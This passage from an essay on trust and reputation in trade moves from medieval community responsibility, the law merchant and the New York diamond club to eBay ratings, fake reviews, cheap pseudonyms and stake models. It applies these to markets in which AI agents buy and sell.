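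Rich merchants also turned against the system. They could borrow on the strength of their own names, and they had goods abroad that a foreign court might seize for a stranger's debt. After such merchants took control of Florence, they began negotiating to leave the system, and in 1279 Venice, Genoa and most of the cities of Tuscany and Lombardy agreed to abolish it. England had abolished it for debts in 1275, without a good replacement. A statute of 1283 describes lenders who had grown poor because the law gave them no quick way to recover their money.

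### Making an operator or a developer answer for its agents

A similar rule for AI agents would let a buyer cheated by one agent claim compensation from the party operating it. If that party didn't pay, traders would refuse to deal with any of its agents. Greif's evidence is about towns, so applying it to AI agents is an argument by analogy.

The rule suits operators well because they already control their agents, keep what they earn and can switch off a faulty one, whereas a medieval town had to find its defaulter and make him pay. In the first section's example, an agent weighs a theft of 30 against future trade worth 38. If an operator had 500 such agents and could lose the trade of all of them over one theft, it would risk 19,000 to gain 30. However, the rule adds no deterrent against an operator that tells all 500 to steal on the same day, because it would gain 15,000 and lose 19,000,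 the same proportion as for a single agent.

An operator could also disown an agent, as the men of Leicester disowned Coventry, or never admit to running it. Medieval lenders dealt with this by expecting a borrower to show which community he belonged to before lending to him. Buyers could likewise insist that an identifiable operator accept responsibility for an agent before paying it in advance, which would give honest operators a reason to come forward.

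Developers are a worse fit, because a developer with many customers is more like a thirteenth-century city that had outgrown the system. Its customers do not know one another, and most have no say in what the others do. The developer may be able to close a dishonest customer's account, but it must first learn of the fraud and prove it, which is much harder when the complaint is about a poor summary than an unpaid debt. If anyone can download and run the model, the developer has no account to close. Large operators with good reputations of their own would also have the same motive as the rich merchants of Florence to seek an exemption, which would leave small operators responsible for one another.

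### A judge with a list of unpaid judgments

In 1261 merchants from Ghent, Ypres and three other towns, who all bought English wool, agreed that none of them would trade with a seller who gave false weight and refused to make amends. Each town appointed one man to judge complaints and persuade wrongdoers to put things right, so a seller could settle before he lost his customers.

Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) modeled a similar idea in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*. In their model, traders never meet the same partner twice and know nothing about the partners they meet. A judge keeps a list of unpaid judgments but has no power to seize anyone's property. They call him the law merchant, which is also a name for medieval commercial law.

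Before a deal, each trader pays the judge to check whether the other has an unpaid judgment. If neither has, they trade. A trader who is cheated can then complain, at a cost, and the judge awards damages if the complaint is true. The cheat can refuse to pay, but the judge then records the debt, and later partners who check the judge's records will refuse to deal with him.

Traders might be tempted to skip the check, since it mainly protects other traders from being cheated. To prevent this, the model allows only those who have paid for a check to complain, so a trader who skips it can expect his partner to cheat him.

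In one of the paper's examples, an honest deal earns 1, less a third for the check. Cheating earns 7, which is 6 more than honesty. The cheater owes damages of 6, but half is lost in the transfer, and the 3 that the victim receives just covers the cost of complaining. With a discount factor of 0.9, the cheater's future honest deals are worth 9 × 2/3, or 6, which is just enough to make him pay the damages. He then gains nothing by cheating. If he expected to trade a little less often, he would keep the money and accept being listed.

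The list can be short because it leaves out everyone who has paid, so a trader who has cheated can recover his good name by paying. The basic model assumes an honest judge who never makes mistakes, but Milgrom and colleagues also consider one who demands bribes from honest traders by threatening to list them falsely. The threat can fail if traders expect that anyone who pays once will have to pay at every later deal. They will then refuse, and the judge will gain nothing and lose his fee.

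This defence works only when cheating is not too profitable, and in the example above it is too profitable. A trader who refuses the bribe misses one deal and keeps future trade worth 6. If he pays the bribe, cheats his next partner and leaves the market, he makes 7 minus the bribe and a third for the check. This is the better choice for him whenever the bribe is below two thirds, so the threat of a false listing leads an otherwise honest trader to cheat. Milgrom and colleagues thought it would be even harder to stop a judge from taking money to keep a real cheat off the list.

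As a historical example, they gave the Champagne fairs, the centre of European trade in the late twelfth and early thirteenth centuries. Officials controlled entry to the fairs, so anyone a merchant met there had presumably paid any judgments against him.

Greif objects that the same officials could imprison a cheat, so merchants may have feared prison more than lost trade. He also doubts that officials could tell who was in good standing. They had no reliable identity documents to check, and a merchant with a bad name could send an overseas agent in his place.

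Edwards and Ogilvie go further in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, finding that public institutions enforced contracts at the fairs. In a column that Naked Capitalism reposted as *Medieval Champagne Fairs* (2015), Ogilvie states that there were no private judges and that a public court sat throughout each fair. Edwards and Ogilvie also reject the idea that merchant communities enforced contracts. Greif's evidence for that idea is a set of regulations from 1260 that let the fair's authorities exclude a defaulter, and then his fellow townsmen if their home courts did not make him pay. On either account, the fairs are a poor example of merchants managing without public power, though the model still shows how a list could work.

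### The diamond dealers of New York

Bernstein (1992), in *Opting Out of the Legal System*, studied the New York Diamond Dealers Club, whose 2,000 members handled about 80% of the rough diamonds that entered the United States. Dealers made binding agreements with a handshake and the words "mazel u'broche". They avoided the courts, partly because the courts were slow and the damages they awarded were uncertain.

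To join the club, a dealer needed at least two years in the trade. The club posted his picture for ten days so that members could object, and then kept him on probation for two years. He also had to agree in writing to take disputes with other members to the club's arbitrators. If he went to court instead, the club would fine or expel him.

The arbitrators kept their judgments secret only as long as the loser paid promptly. *How Community Institutions Create Economic Advantage* (Richman, 2006) explains that the trade's arbitration system publicises broken promises. A dealer therefore had a hearing and a chance to pay before his reputation suffered, much as in the law-merchant model. However, a dealer who often cheated but always paid when caught could look as reliable as an honest one.

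Milgrom and colleagues had admitted that their model did not explain how a trader's bad record at one fair would follow him to the next. The diamond trade dealt with this problem through a world federation of twenty clubs, including New York's, each of which had to enforce the others' judgments as far as local law allowed. Membership of one club gave a dealer the right to trade at all of them, so a dealer expelled in New York could lose access to the others too. He could not escape a judgment by trading through a company either, since the New York club did not recognise limited liability.

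An out-of-town dealer could enter the club's trading hall if a member introduced him and accepted full financial responsibility for what he did there. In return, the member could collect 1% of every deal the visitor made. This resembles the community responsibility system, except that the member chooses to answer for the stranger and is paid for the risk. Dealers had some defence against false rumours, because they could post a rebuttal on the club's bulletin boards.

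Bernstein thought the trade was already moving from reliance on a small, close community towards technology that spread news of reputations cheaply, and that for the moment it had the advantages of both. From the late 1970s, grading certificates allowed people with little expertise to become dealers. Younger dealers, who tended to know their partners less well, often wrote down the main terms of a deal. Richman put more weight than she did on family and community ties, including what merchants could pass on to the next generation.

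Twenty-five years after Bernstein's study, Richman (2017) reported in *An Autopsy of Cooperation* that the merchants trusted each other less and had lost confidence in the arbitration system. New dealers from outside the old families may be part of the reason, but shrinking profits would have had a similar effect, because a dealer who makes less on each stone has less to lose when the club expels him. Bernstein describes such pressure on manufacturers, who paid a fixed price for rough stones and faced growing competition in polished ones.

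## Ratings on eBay and other online marketplaces

Online marketplaces have too many traders to screen newcomers the way the diamond club in New York could, by posting a picture and waiting ten days for members to object. eBay had 84 million buyers and sellers in 2007, according to *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012). A buyer usually paid first and then waited for a parcel from someone known only by a user name. Tadelis writes in *Reputation, Feedback, and Trust in Online Platforms* that many people did not foresee marketplaces where strangers thousands of miles apart trust one another.

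eBay replaced gossip with stored ratings. After each sale, buyer and seller could rate each other as positive, neutral or negative and add a line of comment. The site took the number of people who had given a trader positive ratings, subtracted the number who had given negative ones, and showed the result beside everything that trader offered. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, point out that word of mouth loses much of the information and costs something at each telling. A stored rating reaches millions of possible customers for almost nothing, so the slow letters that troubled the Maghribis are no longer a problem.

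Stored ratings, however, replace only part of what merchants had in traditional networks. Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2004), in *How Effective Are Electronic Reputation Mechanisms?*, note that these networks build trust both because satisfied partners come back and because news of a trader's conduct reaches others. Their laboratory experiment separated the two effects. Buyers decided whether to send money, and sellers then decided whether to ship. Both sides behaved better when buyers could see how a seller had treated other people than without that information, but they behaved best when the same two people kept dealing with each other.

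### What the platform adds

Ratings inform future buyers, and the company that runs the marketplace can also act on them. It can hold the buyer's payment until the goods arrive, refund a cheated buyer, suspend the seller's account, or rank the seller so low in search results that few buyers see the offer. Gatta and colleagues write that central platforms also keep transaction histories and can require verified payment details or business credentials, which make it harder for an excluded seller to return.

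In the first section's example, a seller can steal 30 and risks future trade worth 38. Holding the payment until the buyer accepts the goods reduces the 30, because a seller who sends nothing gets nothing, but it does little about flaws the buyer discovers later. A suspended seller loses the whole 38. The platform blocks the seller for everyone, so no buyer has to turn down a cheap offer to maintain the boycott.

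In eBay's early years, traders seldom used the available services for holding payments, and Resnick and colleagues write that eBay penalized sellers with bad records only when it was pursuing a fraud. The early studies are therefore a better test of what ratings can do alone than anything measured on a modern marketplace.

eBay did restrict who could rate. In 1996 any member could post an opinion about any other member. By 2000 the two had to have traded first. On eBay's Chinese site, ratings from buyers who had not proved their identity did not count towards a seller's score.

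### What a good name is worth

Established sellers tend to get better prices, but they may also take better photographs, answer questions faster and own better goods. To measure the effect of reputation alone, Resnick and his colleagues recruited John Swanson, a postcard dealer with more than 2,000 positive ratings and one negative, who became a co-author. Swanson put together 200 pairs of similar lots of old postcards. He sold one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his own name and the other under one of seven new names. He gave all buyers the same service, and he listed the two lots in different weeks so that buyers would not notice the match.

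The researchers dropped two faulty pairs, leaving 198. Swanson sold 63% of the lots under his own name and 56% under the new names. Taking unsold lots into account, the researchers estimated that buyers would pay 8.1% more for lots under the established name, or a little over a dollar on a typical lot. The estimate is rough, since the data are consistent with a premium of anywhere from about zero to 18%. Some of the premium may also come from Swanson's old customers, who accounted for 24% of the bidding on lots under his own name and 11% on lots under the new names.

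The researchers then tested the effect of bad ratings. They bought lots from three of the new names and left one or two negative ratings, each complaining that the goods were worse than described. Swanson listed 35 more pairs of lots, one lot in each pair under a name with a negative rating and the other under a name without. The names without negative ratings sold 16 lots and those with them sold 14, with no clear difference in price. With so few sales, the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

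Buyers had reason to care about those ratings. In an earlier set of eBay sales, sellers with between 5 and 20 positive ratings and a clean record received a neutral or negative rating on 0.7% of their next sales, compared with 2.5% for similar sellers with one earlier complaint. Resnick and colleagues think that most buyers did not click through to the details. They saw only the score, and a seller with 420 positives and 20 negatives had the same score of 400 as a seller with 400 positives and no complaints. eBay began to show the percentage of positive ratings in 2003.

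*The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortacsu, 2010) followed eBay sellers over time and found a much larger effect. A typical seller's sales grew by 5% a week before the first negative rating and shrank by 8% a week after it. If those rates lasted ten weeks, a seller who began with 100 sales a week would grow to 163 at the first rate or fall to 43 at the second. Later negative ratings did much less damage, and they arrived 25% faster than the first.

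The postcard experiment kept service the same when the ratings were bad, but in the sellers' histories, the first complaint may have come just as a seller was getting careless or running short of stock. That would hurt sales even if nobody read the rating. Later complaints arrived faster, perhaps because sellers who had lost a perfect record had less to protect and tried less hard, or perhaps because the trouble that caused the first complaint continued.

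Buyers on Agora, an online market for illegal goods that closed in August 2015, could hardly go to court over bad drugs, and *Reputation Dynamics in a Market for Illicit Drugs* (2017) describes a bad review as their only recourse. Sellers with poor first ratings charged the same prices as sellers with good ones, since a few early reviews reveal little about quality. In the postcard experiment, too, the new names gained nothing measurable from their first dozen or so positive ratings.

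An 8% premium for a good reputation would not deter much theft by itself. Suppose a seller charges $15 a lot, earns an extra $1.21 on each sale because of its reputation, and values each sale 95% as much as the one before. The premiums on all future sales are then worth about $23 today. A seller who would lose them for good after one $15 theft does better to stay honest, but one who can collect three payments before the first complaint appears can take up to $45, which is more than the premiums are worth.

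### Why dissatisfied buyers kept quiet

eBay's ratings were implausibly good. *Engineering Trust*, by Bolton and colleagues, used data on about 743,000 eBay users, two thirds of whom had a perfect record. Yet it cites an estimate by Dellarocas and Wood that about 21% of eBay transactions left the buyer at least mildly dissatisfied.

Part of the reason is that sellers retaliate against buyers who rate them badly. Bolton and colleagues examined some 700,000 transactions from 2006 and 2007. Buyers and sellers each left a rating about 70% of the time. If they had decided independently, both would have left one in 49% of sales, but both did in 64%. When both ratings were negative, the seller rated second in more than 85% of cases. Sellers who left a negative rating typically did so within a day of receiving a negative one, but three days after receiving a positive one.

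Retaliation made up less than 1.2% of the cases where both sides left a rating, but the threat of it affected many more. Buyers cared about their own records, partly because about 65% of traders both bought and sold. Some waited for the seller to rate first, and others left no rating. Reciprocity also helped get a great many satisfactory sales onto the record, because sellers would promise a good rating in return for one.

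If unhappy buyers tend to stay silent, a high share of unrated sales suggests that a seller has more unhappy buyers. Suppose two sellers each have 100 sales and no negative ratings, but one has 80 positive ratings and the other has 50. Both have 100% positive ratings, but dividing by all sales instead of rated sales gives 80% and 50%. Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, proposed this measure and tested it in an experiment on eBay's search results. Buyers whose results favoured sellers with a high score were more likely to come back and buy again. eBay did not have to publish the score, so sellers had little reason to pester buyers for ratings.

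### Hiding the rating from the person rated

Bolton and colleagues advised eBay on how to stop retaliation and compared two remedies. In a blind system, neither side sees the other's rating until both have rated or the deadline has passed. In a one-sided system, only the buyer rates.

Other marketplaces had already tried versions of both. RentACoder, a site where programmers bid for work, switched to blind ratings in 2005. The correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21. Average ratings hardly changed, but programmers received fewer ratings. On MercadoLivre, eBay's blind-rating site in Brazil, buyers gave neutral, negative or later withdrawn ratings in 18.7% of cases, compared with 1.4% on the American site. Brazil's postal and payment systems may account for some of that gap.

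In a laboratory market designed to isolate the effect of the rules, 192 students in Cologne traded with one another. In each of 60 rounds, three buyers bid for an item and the winner paid. The seller then chose the item's quality, from 0 to 100%, and full quality cost the seller 100. If the winner valued a perfect item at 200 and paid 150, each side gained 50 at full quality. If the seller delivered nothing, the seller kept the 150 and the buyer lost it. Leaving a rating cost the rater 1.

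One group of students used eBay's old rules, another used blind ratings, and a third used the old rules plus an extra rating that only buyers could give. Under the old rules, the market achieved 47% of the possible gains from trade. The extra buyer rating raised that share by 27%. Blind ratings raised it by 16%, though that difference could have been chance. They also made students less willing to rate.

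Ratings became more useful under both new systems because buyers judged middling quality more harshly. A seller with a score of 10 had about a 50% chance of delivering high quality under the old system and about an 80% chance under either new one. But quality and prices fell towards zero near the end of the 60 rounds in all three versions. Evidently many sellers had delivered good quality only because they expected future sales.

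eBay adopted the one-sided option in spring 2007. Buyers could now also rate a seller from one to five on matters such as the accuracy of the description, and the seller saw only averages. Of the buyers who gave the lowest marks in private, about 15% still left a positive public rating. They had good reason to, since sellers answered a negative public rating with one of their own 47% of the time, but almost never retaliated when the complaint appeared only in the anonymous marks.

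### Why the stars keep rising

Ratings can become too generous even without retaliation. Filippas, Horton and Golden found in *Reputation Inflation* (2022) that average seller ratings rose substantially over time in five online marketplaces. On one of them, a market for freelance work, the average rose from below 4 stars to about 4.8 in nine years, according to *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (2018).

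The work might have improved. In *Reputation in the Long-Run*, an earlier version of the research, Filippas, Horton and Golden attributed some of the rise in ratings to more satisfied customers but at least 35% to 45% of it to lower standards. They explain the lower standards with a model in which a rating means whatever future customers take it to mean. If the average is 4.5, a freelancer with a 4 looks poor and loses work, so a client who thought the job was fine and doesn't want to harm the freelancer gives a 5. That raises the average, and soon a 4.5 looks poor as well.

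The marketplace then introduced private feedback, which freelancers and future clients could not see. Clients were candid, and their private feedback predicted a freelancer's later performance better than the public stars did. When the platform began using this feedback publicly, the private ratings became inflated too. The problem seems inherent to public ratings. A bad rating deters misconduct because it leads to less work for the seller, and clients hesitate to give one for the same reason.

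Clients should be even more hesitant to complain when a complaint can get a supplier excluded. *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms* (2011) points out that the client then loses that supplier too. A client who depends on a slightly dishonest supplier may prefer to put up with the dishonesty.

*The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard* (2025) models a platform that earns money from trade and chooses how accurate its ratings will be. When accuracy is costly, the platform gains by being lenient, even if every buyer rates honestly. Milgrom and colleagues worried that a law merchant would take bribes to keep a cheat off the list. A marketplace has a reason to protect a cheat even without a bribe, because it earns a fee on the cheat's sales.

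### Bought reviews and machine-written ones

Requiring a purchase before a review does not keep out false praise if the seller pays for the purchase. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) describes how sellers on Amazon recruited shoppers in private Facebook groups. A shopper bought the product, left a five-star review, and got the money back from the seller, and the sale looked genuine to Amazon.

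The researchers identified products offered in these groups and tracked them on Amazon. Ratings and the number of reviews rose while a seller was buying reviews. Once the buying stopped, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for new products. This suggests that the fake reviews mostly promoted poor products and misled the people who bought them. If good but unknown products had been using fake reviews as advertising, later reviews from real customers would have confirmed the praise.

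Language models remove the work of writing fake reviews. In *Large Language Models as "Hidden Persuaders"*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked people to tell real product reviews from machine-written ones. Participants were right 50.8% of the time, about the same as chance, and language models did no better on the same test. A marketplace can therefore learn little about whether a review is real from its wording, and has to look at who paid, from which account, and what else that account has bought.

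Since October 2024, a US Federal Trade Commission rule has banned buying and selling fake reviews, including those generated by AI, and allowed fines for knowing violations. Britain banned fake reviews in April 2025 and requires platforms to take reasonable steps against them. These rules are easier to enforce against a company with a name, an address and assets than against an anonymous operator abroad, for the same reasons that it is hard to sue over a bad summary.

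### Choosing a seller and deterring a cheat

Ratings could improve a market by helping buyers find sellers who were already reliable, or by making unreliable sellers behave better. The theory in the first section is about improving sellers' behavior, and joint sanctions depend on that effect.

There is strong evidence that ratings help buyers choose. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024) found in *Learning from Online Ratings* that after 25 transactions, ratings predicted a seller's type with a likelihood of over 95%. When eBay introduced the anonymous marks in 2007, sellers who scored well on them became more likely to sell their goods, and those who scored badly became less likely to.

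Deterrence is harder to observe because there is no record of the thefts it prevents. The best evidence comes from 2008, when eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) compared the anonymous ratings that buyers gave the same sellers before and after the change. Bad sellers did not leave in greater numbers, which they should have done if ratings only sorted good sellers from bad. Buyers became more satisfied, and the gain was largest among sellers who had scored poorly before, although these still scored worse than the rest. Chance would lift some poor scores, but the overall improvement suggests that sellers began to take more care once they could no longer discourage complaints by threatening a negative rating in return.

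Deterrence also worked in the laboratory market until the last rounds, when it collapsed. Cabral and Hortacsu found a similar pattern on eBay, where sellers received negative ratings more often just before they left than over their careers as a whole. Some were probably failing businesses. Others may have first decided to leave and then exploited their good reputations.

Most of the improvement in these studies also came from sellers taking more care, such as by shipping faster, describing items more accurately and packing them better. A seller who can disappear with a large sum is a different problem, for which payment holds and suspensions probably matter more than star ratings.

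### When AI agents write and read the ratings

The findings about buyers who leave no rating should apply less if AI agents do the rating. An agent can easily report every purchase, and if it normally does, a missing report is suspicious. But it can report only the problems it notices. If a seller summarizes 600 contracts with a cheaper model than it promised and the summaries look good, the buyer's agent will record 600 satisfactory jobs and miss the fraud.

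Agents should also be better readers. The buyers of postcards looked at one number and overlooked complaints that would have told them the risk was more than three times as high. An AI agent can read the whole history before it spends five cents, compare complaints across sellers, and give less weight to raters with no history of their own. (The invented complaints in the postcard experiment came from accounts with no ratings, and two of them appeared within a minute of each other. A careful reader would have been right to distrust them.)

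AI agents need not feel the embarrassment that causes part of rating inflation, but their operators can still have reasons to be generous. If the same firm buys and sells, an honest complaint may bring a bad rating in return, as it did for the majority of eBay traders who did both. One-sided and blind ratings therefore remain worth having. Blind ratings need a short deadline, however. Bolton and colleagues warn that a cheating seller can withhold its own rating to delay the buyer's and keep deceiving others in the meantime. A three-week delay exposes a few dozen buyers when a person is shipping parcels, but an AI agent could serve thousands of buyers in an afternoon.

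The larger change is that an operator can instruct an agent to lie and rely on it to do so every time. Amazon sellers who wanted fake reviews had to find willing shoppers and refund them one by one. An operator who controls both the buying and the selling agent pays itself and loses only the fees. Its agents can also file false complaints about a competitor, or about a supplier whose prices it wants to push down.

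*Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms* describes a simple defence against buyers who file a false complaint to get a lower price next time, which is to count only a seller's most recent ratings. If the score uses the last 50 and at least 50 other customers buy before the liar returns, the false complaint no longer counts and the liar pays the normal price. This works against a person who buys a few times a year. An agent that orders 600 summaries in a row returns before anyone else has bought, so the platform would have to count the last 50 customers instead of the last 50 purchases.

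Even honest ratings may predict less about AI agents than about human sellers. Buyers on eBay could tell what a seller was like after 25 sales because a seller's habits change slowly. An operator can replace the model behind an agent overnight and keep the agent's name and ratings. The old ratings then describe a model the agent no longer uses, whether the operator meant to upgrade the agent or to defraud buyers.

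eBay's ratings also had a company behind them that wanted the marketplace to last, could see every sale, and could suspend an account. Two agents that trade directly over x402 have no such company. Part of the gap can be filled by software: Gatta and colleagues describe ERC-8183, a standard proposed in February 2026, under which a client locks up the payment for a job and an evaluator decides whether the seller receives it or the client gets it back. The money is then safe from a seller who delivers nothing. Someone still has to judge whether a poor summary deserves payment, and both sides have to trust whoever does.

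## Discarding a bad record by taking a new name

On the file-sharing networks of the early 2000s, people downloaded music and films from one another's computers. Users could save bandwidth by taking files and offering none, so some networks kept track of who contributed. Naroditsky and Zhang's *P2P Incentives* gives KaZaA as an example and calls the way around such records "leech, flee, repeat". A user with a bad record could reinstall the program and return as a new user.

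*Free-riding and whitewashing in peer-to-peer systems* (Feldman, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2004) models users who differ in their willingness to contribute. Each user weighs that willingness against the current burden of contributing to decide whether to share or free-ride. If users are not generous enough on average, the network needs some intervention to survive, such as poorer service for free-riders. Users can escape this penalty by whitewashing, which means returning under a new name. The network cannot tell a returning free-rider from a newcomer, so it can deter whitewashing only by giving both poor service.

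### Why newcomers have to pay

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes the same problem in online support groups. One group expelled a woman for inventing an eating disorder. She moved on to a group for survivors of sexual abuse, which also found her out, and was last heard from telling another group that she was dying of AIDS. After an impostor fooled a group for parents of premature babies, members agreed to let a coordinator check that they were such parents, and the suspicion put some newcomers off.

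Their model uses much the same game as Kandori's, in which two honest traders earn 1 each. Here a trader who cheats an honest partner earns 2, and the partner loses 1. After each round, a fixed fraction α of the traders leaves and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the complete history of every name, but traders can take a new name for free.

If names were permanent, traders could keep one another honest by cheating anyone who broke the rules in the previous round. If new names are free, the offender can avoid this punishment by returning as a newcomer. Traders could agree instead that a single act of cheating ends honest dealing for everybody. That would work among traders who never made mistakes, but one mistake or one vandal would ruin the market, and Friedman and Resnick find it hard to imagine that nobody would ruin it for fun. Ending honest dealing for only a few rounds doesn't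 solve the problem, since somebody in a large market makes a mistake in almost every round.

Making newcomers "pay their dues" does work. Under this rule, a newcomer deals honestly with established traders, who cheat it some of the time. An established trader who cheats when the rule doesn't allow it gains 1 in that round but has to return as a newcomer in the next, and newcomers are cheated just often enough to cancel the gain. If a tenth of the traders leave each round, established traders have to cheat newcomers about 58% of the time. The average trader then earns about 9.5 over ten rounds, instead of the 10 it would earn if everyone were honest.

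In general, if a share α of traders leaves each round, distrust of newcomers costs the market α / (2 − α) of what it could earn. That is about 5% when a tenth leave and 14% when a quarter do, so the loss is largest where traders come and go quickly.

A newcomer penalty is the worse terms that an identity without a record must accept. In practice, the penalty can be milder than being cheated outright. For example, an eBay seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before mailing the goods. Among people who traded cards from the game Magic, the one without a reputation had to send a card first.

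### Why a cleverer rating rule does not help

Mistreating newcomers who have done nothing wrong seems wasteful. Traders could demand dues only after a round in which somebody cheated, but in a large market that is nearly every round. They could also adjust the dues to the amount of cheating in the previous round, but one more cheater would hardly change that amount, so a cheater returning under a new name would still face almost the same terms as a genuine newcomer.

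To deter cheating, the terms offered to a trader with a new name must be worse than an established trader's by at least the gain from cheating, and genuine newcomers have to accept them too. Friedman and Resnick prove that no rule can do noticeably better than these dues when the market is large compared with the error rate. Better information would not change this result, because traders in the model already have complete and accurate histories. Starting newcomers with small deals would waste more, because with dues, established traders receive part of what newcomers lose.

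An entry fee for each new name lets traders treat newcomers well from the first deal. If the market shares the fees out among its traders, those who stay for an average time get their money back, but those who leave early lose money, and others may stay on just to collect their share. If the market keeps the fees, poorer traders may not join. For example, a lifetime of honest trade might be worth 10, and some traders might be so rich that a fee hurts them only a hundredth as much as it hurts the poor. The fee would then have to be about 111 to stop the rich from cheating, but no poor trader would pay more than 10.

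Friedman and Resnick prefer to give each person one free pseudonym per market. An intermediary checks who the applicant is but never learns which pseudonym the applicant uses. They compare the method, called a blind signature, to an envelope lined with carbon paper. The applicant writes a pseudonym on a letter and seals it inside. After checking that this person has not applied before, the intermediary signs the outside, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter. The applicant then takes out the letter and can use it to prove that the pseudonym is genuine. Anybody may still trade under a name without this signature, but others will distrust it.

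Limiting each trader to one pseudonym removes the newcomer penalty without shutting out the poor, although a cheat might borrow a friend's identity to get a second one. It also makes a false listing more serious, because the trader can't escape it by taking a new name. Friedman and Resnick's rule for permanent names punishes an offence for only one round, so a mistake does limited harm. A permanent blacklist would exclude a wrongly listed trader for good. In a market of AI agents, the pseudonym would have to belong to the operator, because an operator can create any number of agents.

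### Thirty-one jobs for nothing

The seller in the first section's example earns 2 a job, can steal 30, and values each next job at 0.95 of the one before. Its future trade is worth 38, which is enough to keep it honest if it cannot change its name. Now suppose that new names are free, and that buyers pay a newcomer only its costs for the first n jobs. A seller that steals and starts again has 30 at once, and after n unpaid jobs it is earning 2 a job again. It stays honest if

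30 + 38 × 0.95ⁿ < 38

Without a newcomer penalty, the left side is 68 and stealing is clearly profitable. The left side falls to 38.16 after 30 unpaid jobs and 37.75 after 31, so newcomers have to work 31 unpaid jobs before theft stops being profitable.

Honest newcomers must do the same unpaid work, which reduces the value of their future trade from 38 to 7.75 when they start. This loss is slightly larger than the theft it prevents. An entry fee would not help them much, because it would also have to be more than 30. If a seller could steal 38 or more, no amount of unpaid work would be enough to deter the theft.

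The example assumes that all buyers learn of a theft at once, that newcomers find work as easily as established sellers, and that nobody trusts a newcomer with anything worth stealing. It also assumes that a seller can't do paid and unpaid work at the same time, which is reasonable for a person. But an operator can have a second agent work through the 31 jobs while the first is still earning, and then steal with the first. Since buyers cover the second agent's costs, the spare name is almost free. To deter such an operator, each new name has to cost real money, through a fee or through work done at a loss.

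### When a better reputation makes theft more tempting

The seller in the example goes from no trust to full trust in a single step. In the model by Gatta and colleagues, trust grows gradually and has two parts. The level of a reputation is how good the ratings are, and its maturity is how much recent evidence supports them.

ERC-8004 is an Ethereum standard for public registries of AI agents' identities, ratings and validations. *AgentValve* (2026) cites measurements showing that one top rating is enough to lift the median rated agent above a score of 90. Submitting that rating costs about 5.5 cents on Ethereum. A buyer who looks only at the score cannot tell an agent with one top rating from one with a thousand satisfied customers.

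In the model, business grows with both level and maturity, and raising either one adds more business when the other is high. The simulations by Gatta and colleagues calculate business as the square root of level times maturity. An agent with a level of 0.9 gets 90% of the maximum business if its maturity is also 0.9, but only 30% if its maturity is 0.1.

In each period the agent either continues honestly or steals. If it continues, it earns a fee on its business and chooses how much to spend on quality, which improves its later ratings. If it steals, it takes a share of the money customers have entrusted to it, pays a fixed cost to re-establish itself, and starts again with almost no reputation. Gatta and colleagues define temptation as the value of stealing minus the value of continuing.

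Their simulations assume a fee of 6% of the agent's business and a theft of 70% of it. If an agent can have at most $1,000 of business a period, starting again costs $50 in their set-up, and a new identity begins with $10 of business. Suppose also that the next period is worth 0.9 of this one, and that reputations change so slowly that each agent's business stays about the same.

An agent with $400 of business earns $24 a period, which is worth $240 if it continues indefinitely. If the agent steals, it takes $280, pays $50 to start again and expects about $5 from its new identity, for a net gain of $235. This is slightly less than it would make honestly, so it stays honest. An agent with $800 of business would get $480 from honesty and $515 from theft, so it steals. Theft becomes more profitable than honesty when an agent has more than about $446 of business.

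A better reputation raises temptation here because each dollar of business offers 70 cents to a thief and only 60 cents in present and future fees. In general, when reputations change slowly and there is no stake, temptation rises with reputation if

θ > f / (1 − δ)

where θ is the share that the agent can steal, f is the fee and δ is the discount factor. If δ were 0.95, the fees on each dollar would be worth $1.20, and a better reputation would make the agent more reliable. Gatta and colleagues note that δ is closer to 1 when clients arrive more often, so a steady flow of work helps. If ratings respond quickly to recent conduct, the rule no longer holds everywhere, and temptation can rise over some ranges of reputation and fall over others.

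A thief may also do better to keep its name if the theft adds only one bad rating to a long record, since most of its reputation survives. In the simulations, theft generally attracted more agents when they could continue under a damaged name than when they had to start again under a new one. If buyers distrust new names, a registry that averages a theft into thousands of good ratings may therefore deter theft less than one that lets the thief discard its record by taking a new name.

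### What a stake costs honest agents

Suppose the agent with $800 of business must post a stake of 10% of that amount, or $80. Tying up the money costs it 3% of the stake each period, or $2.40, which is 5% of the fees. Honesty is now worth $456 and theft $435, so the agent stays honest. In this simplified version, a 10% stake is enough to keep agents of every size honest.

An agent that cares nothing about the future needs a much larger stake. With $1,000 of business, it would have to deposit about $610, and tying up that money would cost an honest agent about 30% of its fees. Stakes are therefore more expensive for short-lived agents, which reputation fails to restrain, than for agents that already have a lot to lose.

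If a deposit is expensive enough to hold, an agent can save money by forfeiting it. At a discount factor of 0.975, a dollar that costs 5 cents a period to tie up costs $2 over the long run, twice what the agent loses by forfeiting it. A larger deposit can then make stealing more tempting for agents with a lot of business. They still don't steal in the model, because agents that value the future so highly also have enough future fees to stay honest. Gatta and colleagues leave open what happens if the deposit costs more to hold than the agent earns in fees.

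Stakes can also lower the quality of honest work. The cost of the deposit makes extra business less profitable, so an agent has less reason to spend money to earn better ratings. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents theft. They have not yet tested their model against data from real agent markets.

The model also assumes that only agents that have stolen lose their stakes, but in practice somebody has to decide which agents those are. Friedman and Resnick favoured entry fees over such deposits because fees need no authority to judge misconduct. If an honest agent had a 2% chance each period of losing its $80 stake to a mistaken judgment, that would cost it an average of $1.60 a period on top of the $2.40.

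### When the name stays and the seller changes

If a good name takes 31 unpaid jobs to build, somebody will want to buy one. In the example, an honest newcomer gains 30.25 by taking over an established name instead of starting with a new one.

*What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) models firms whose only asset is a name, with customers who cannot see when it changes hands. In the model, the market for names is always active, and good sellers are never the only buyers of good names. In *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (Tadelis, 2001), the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure.

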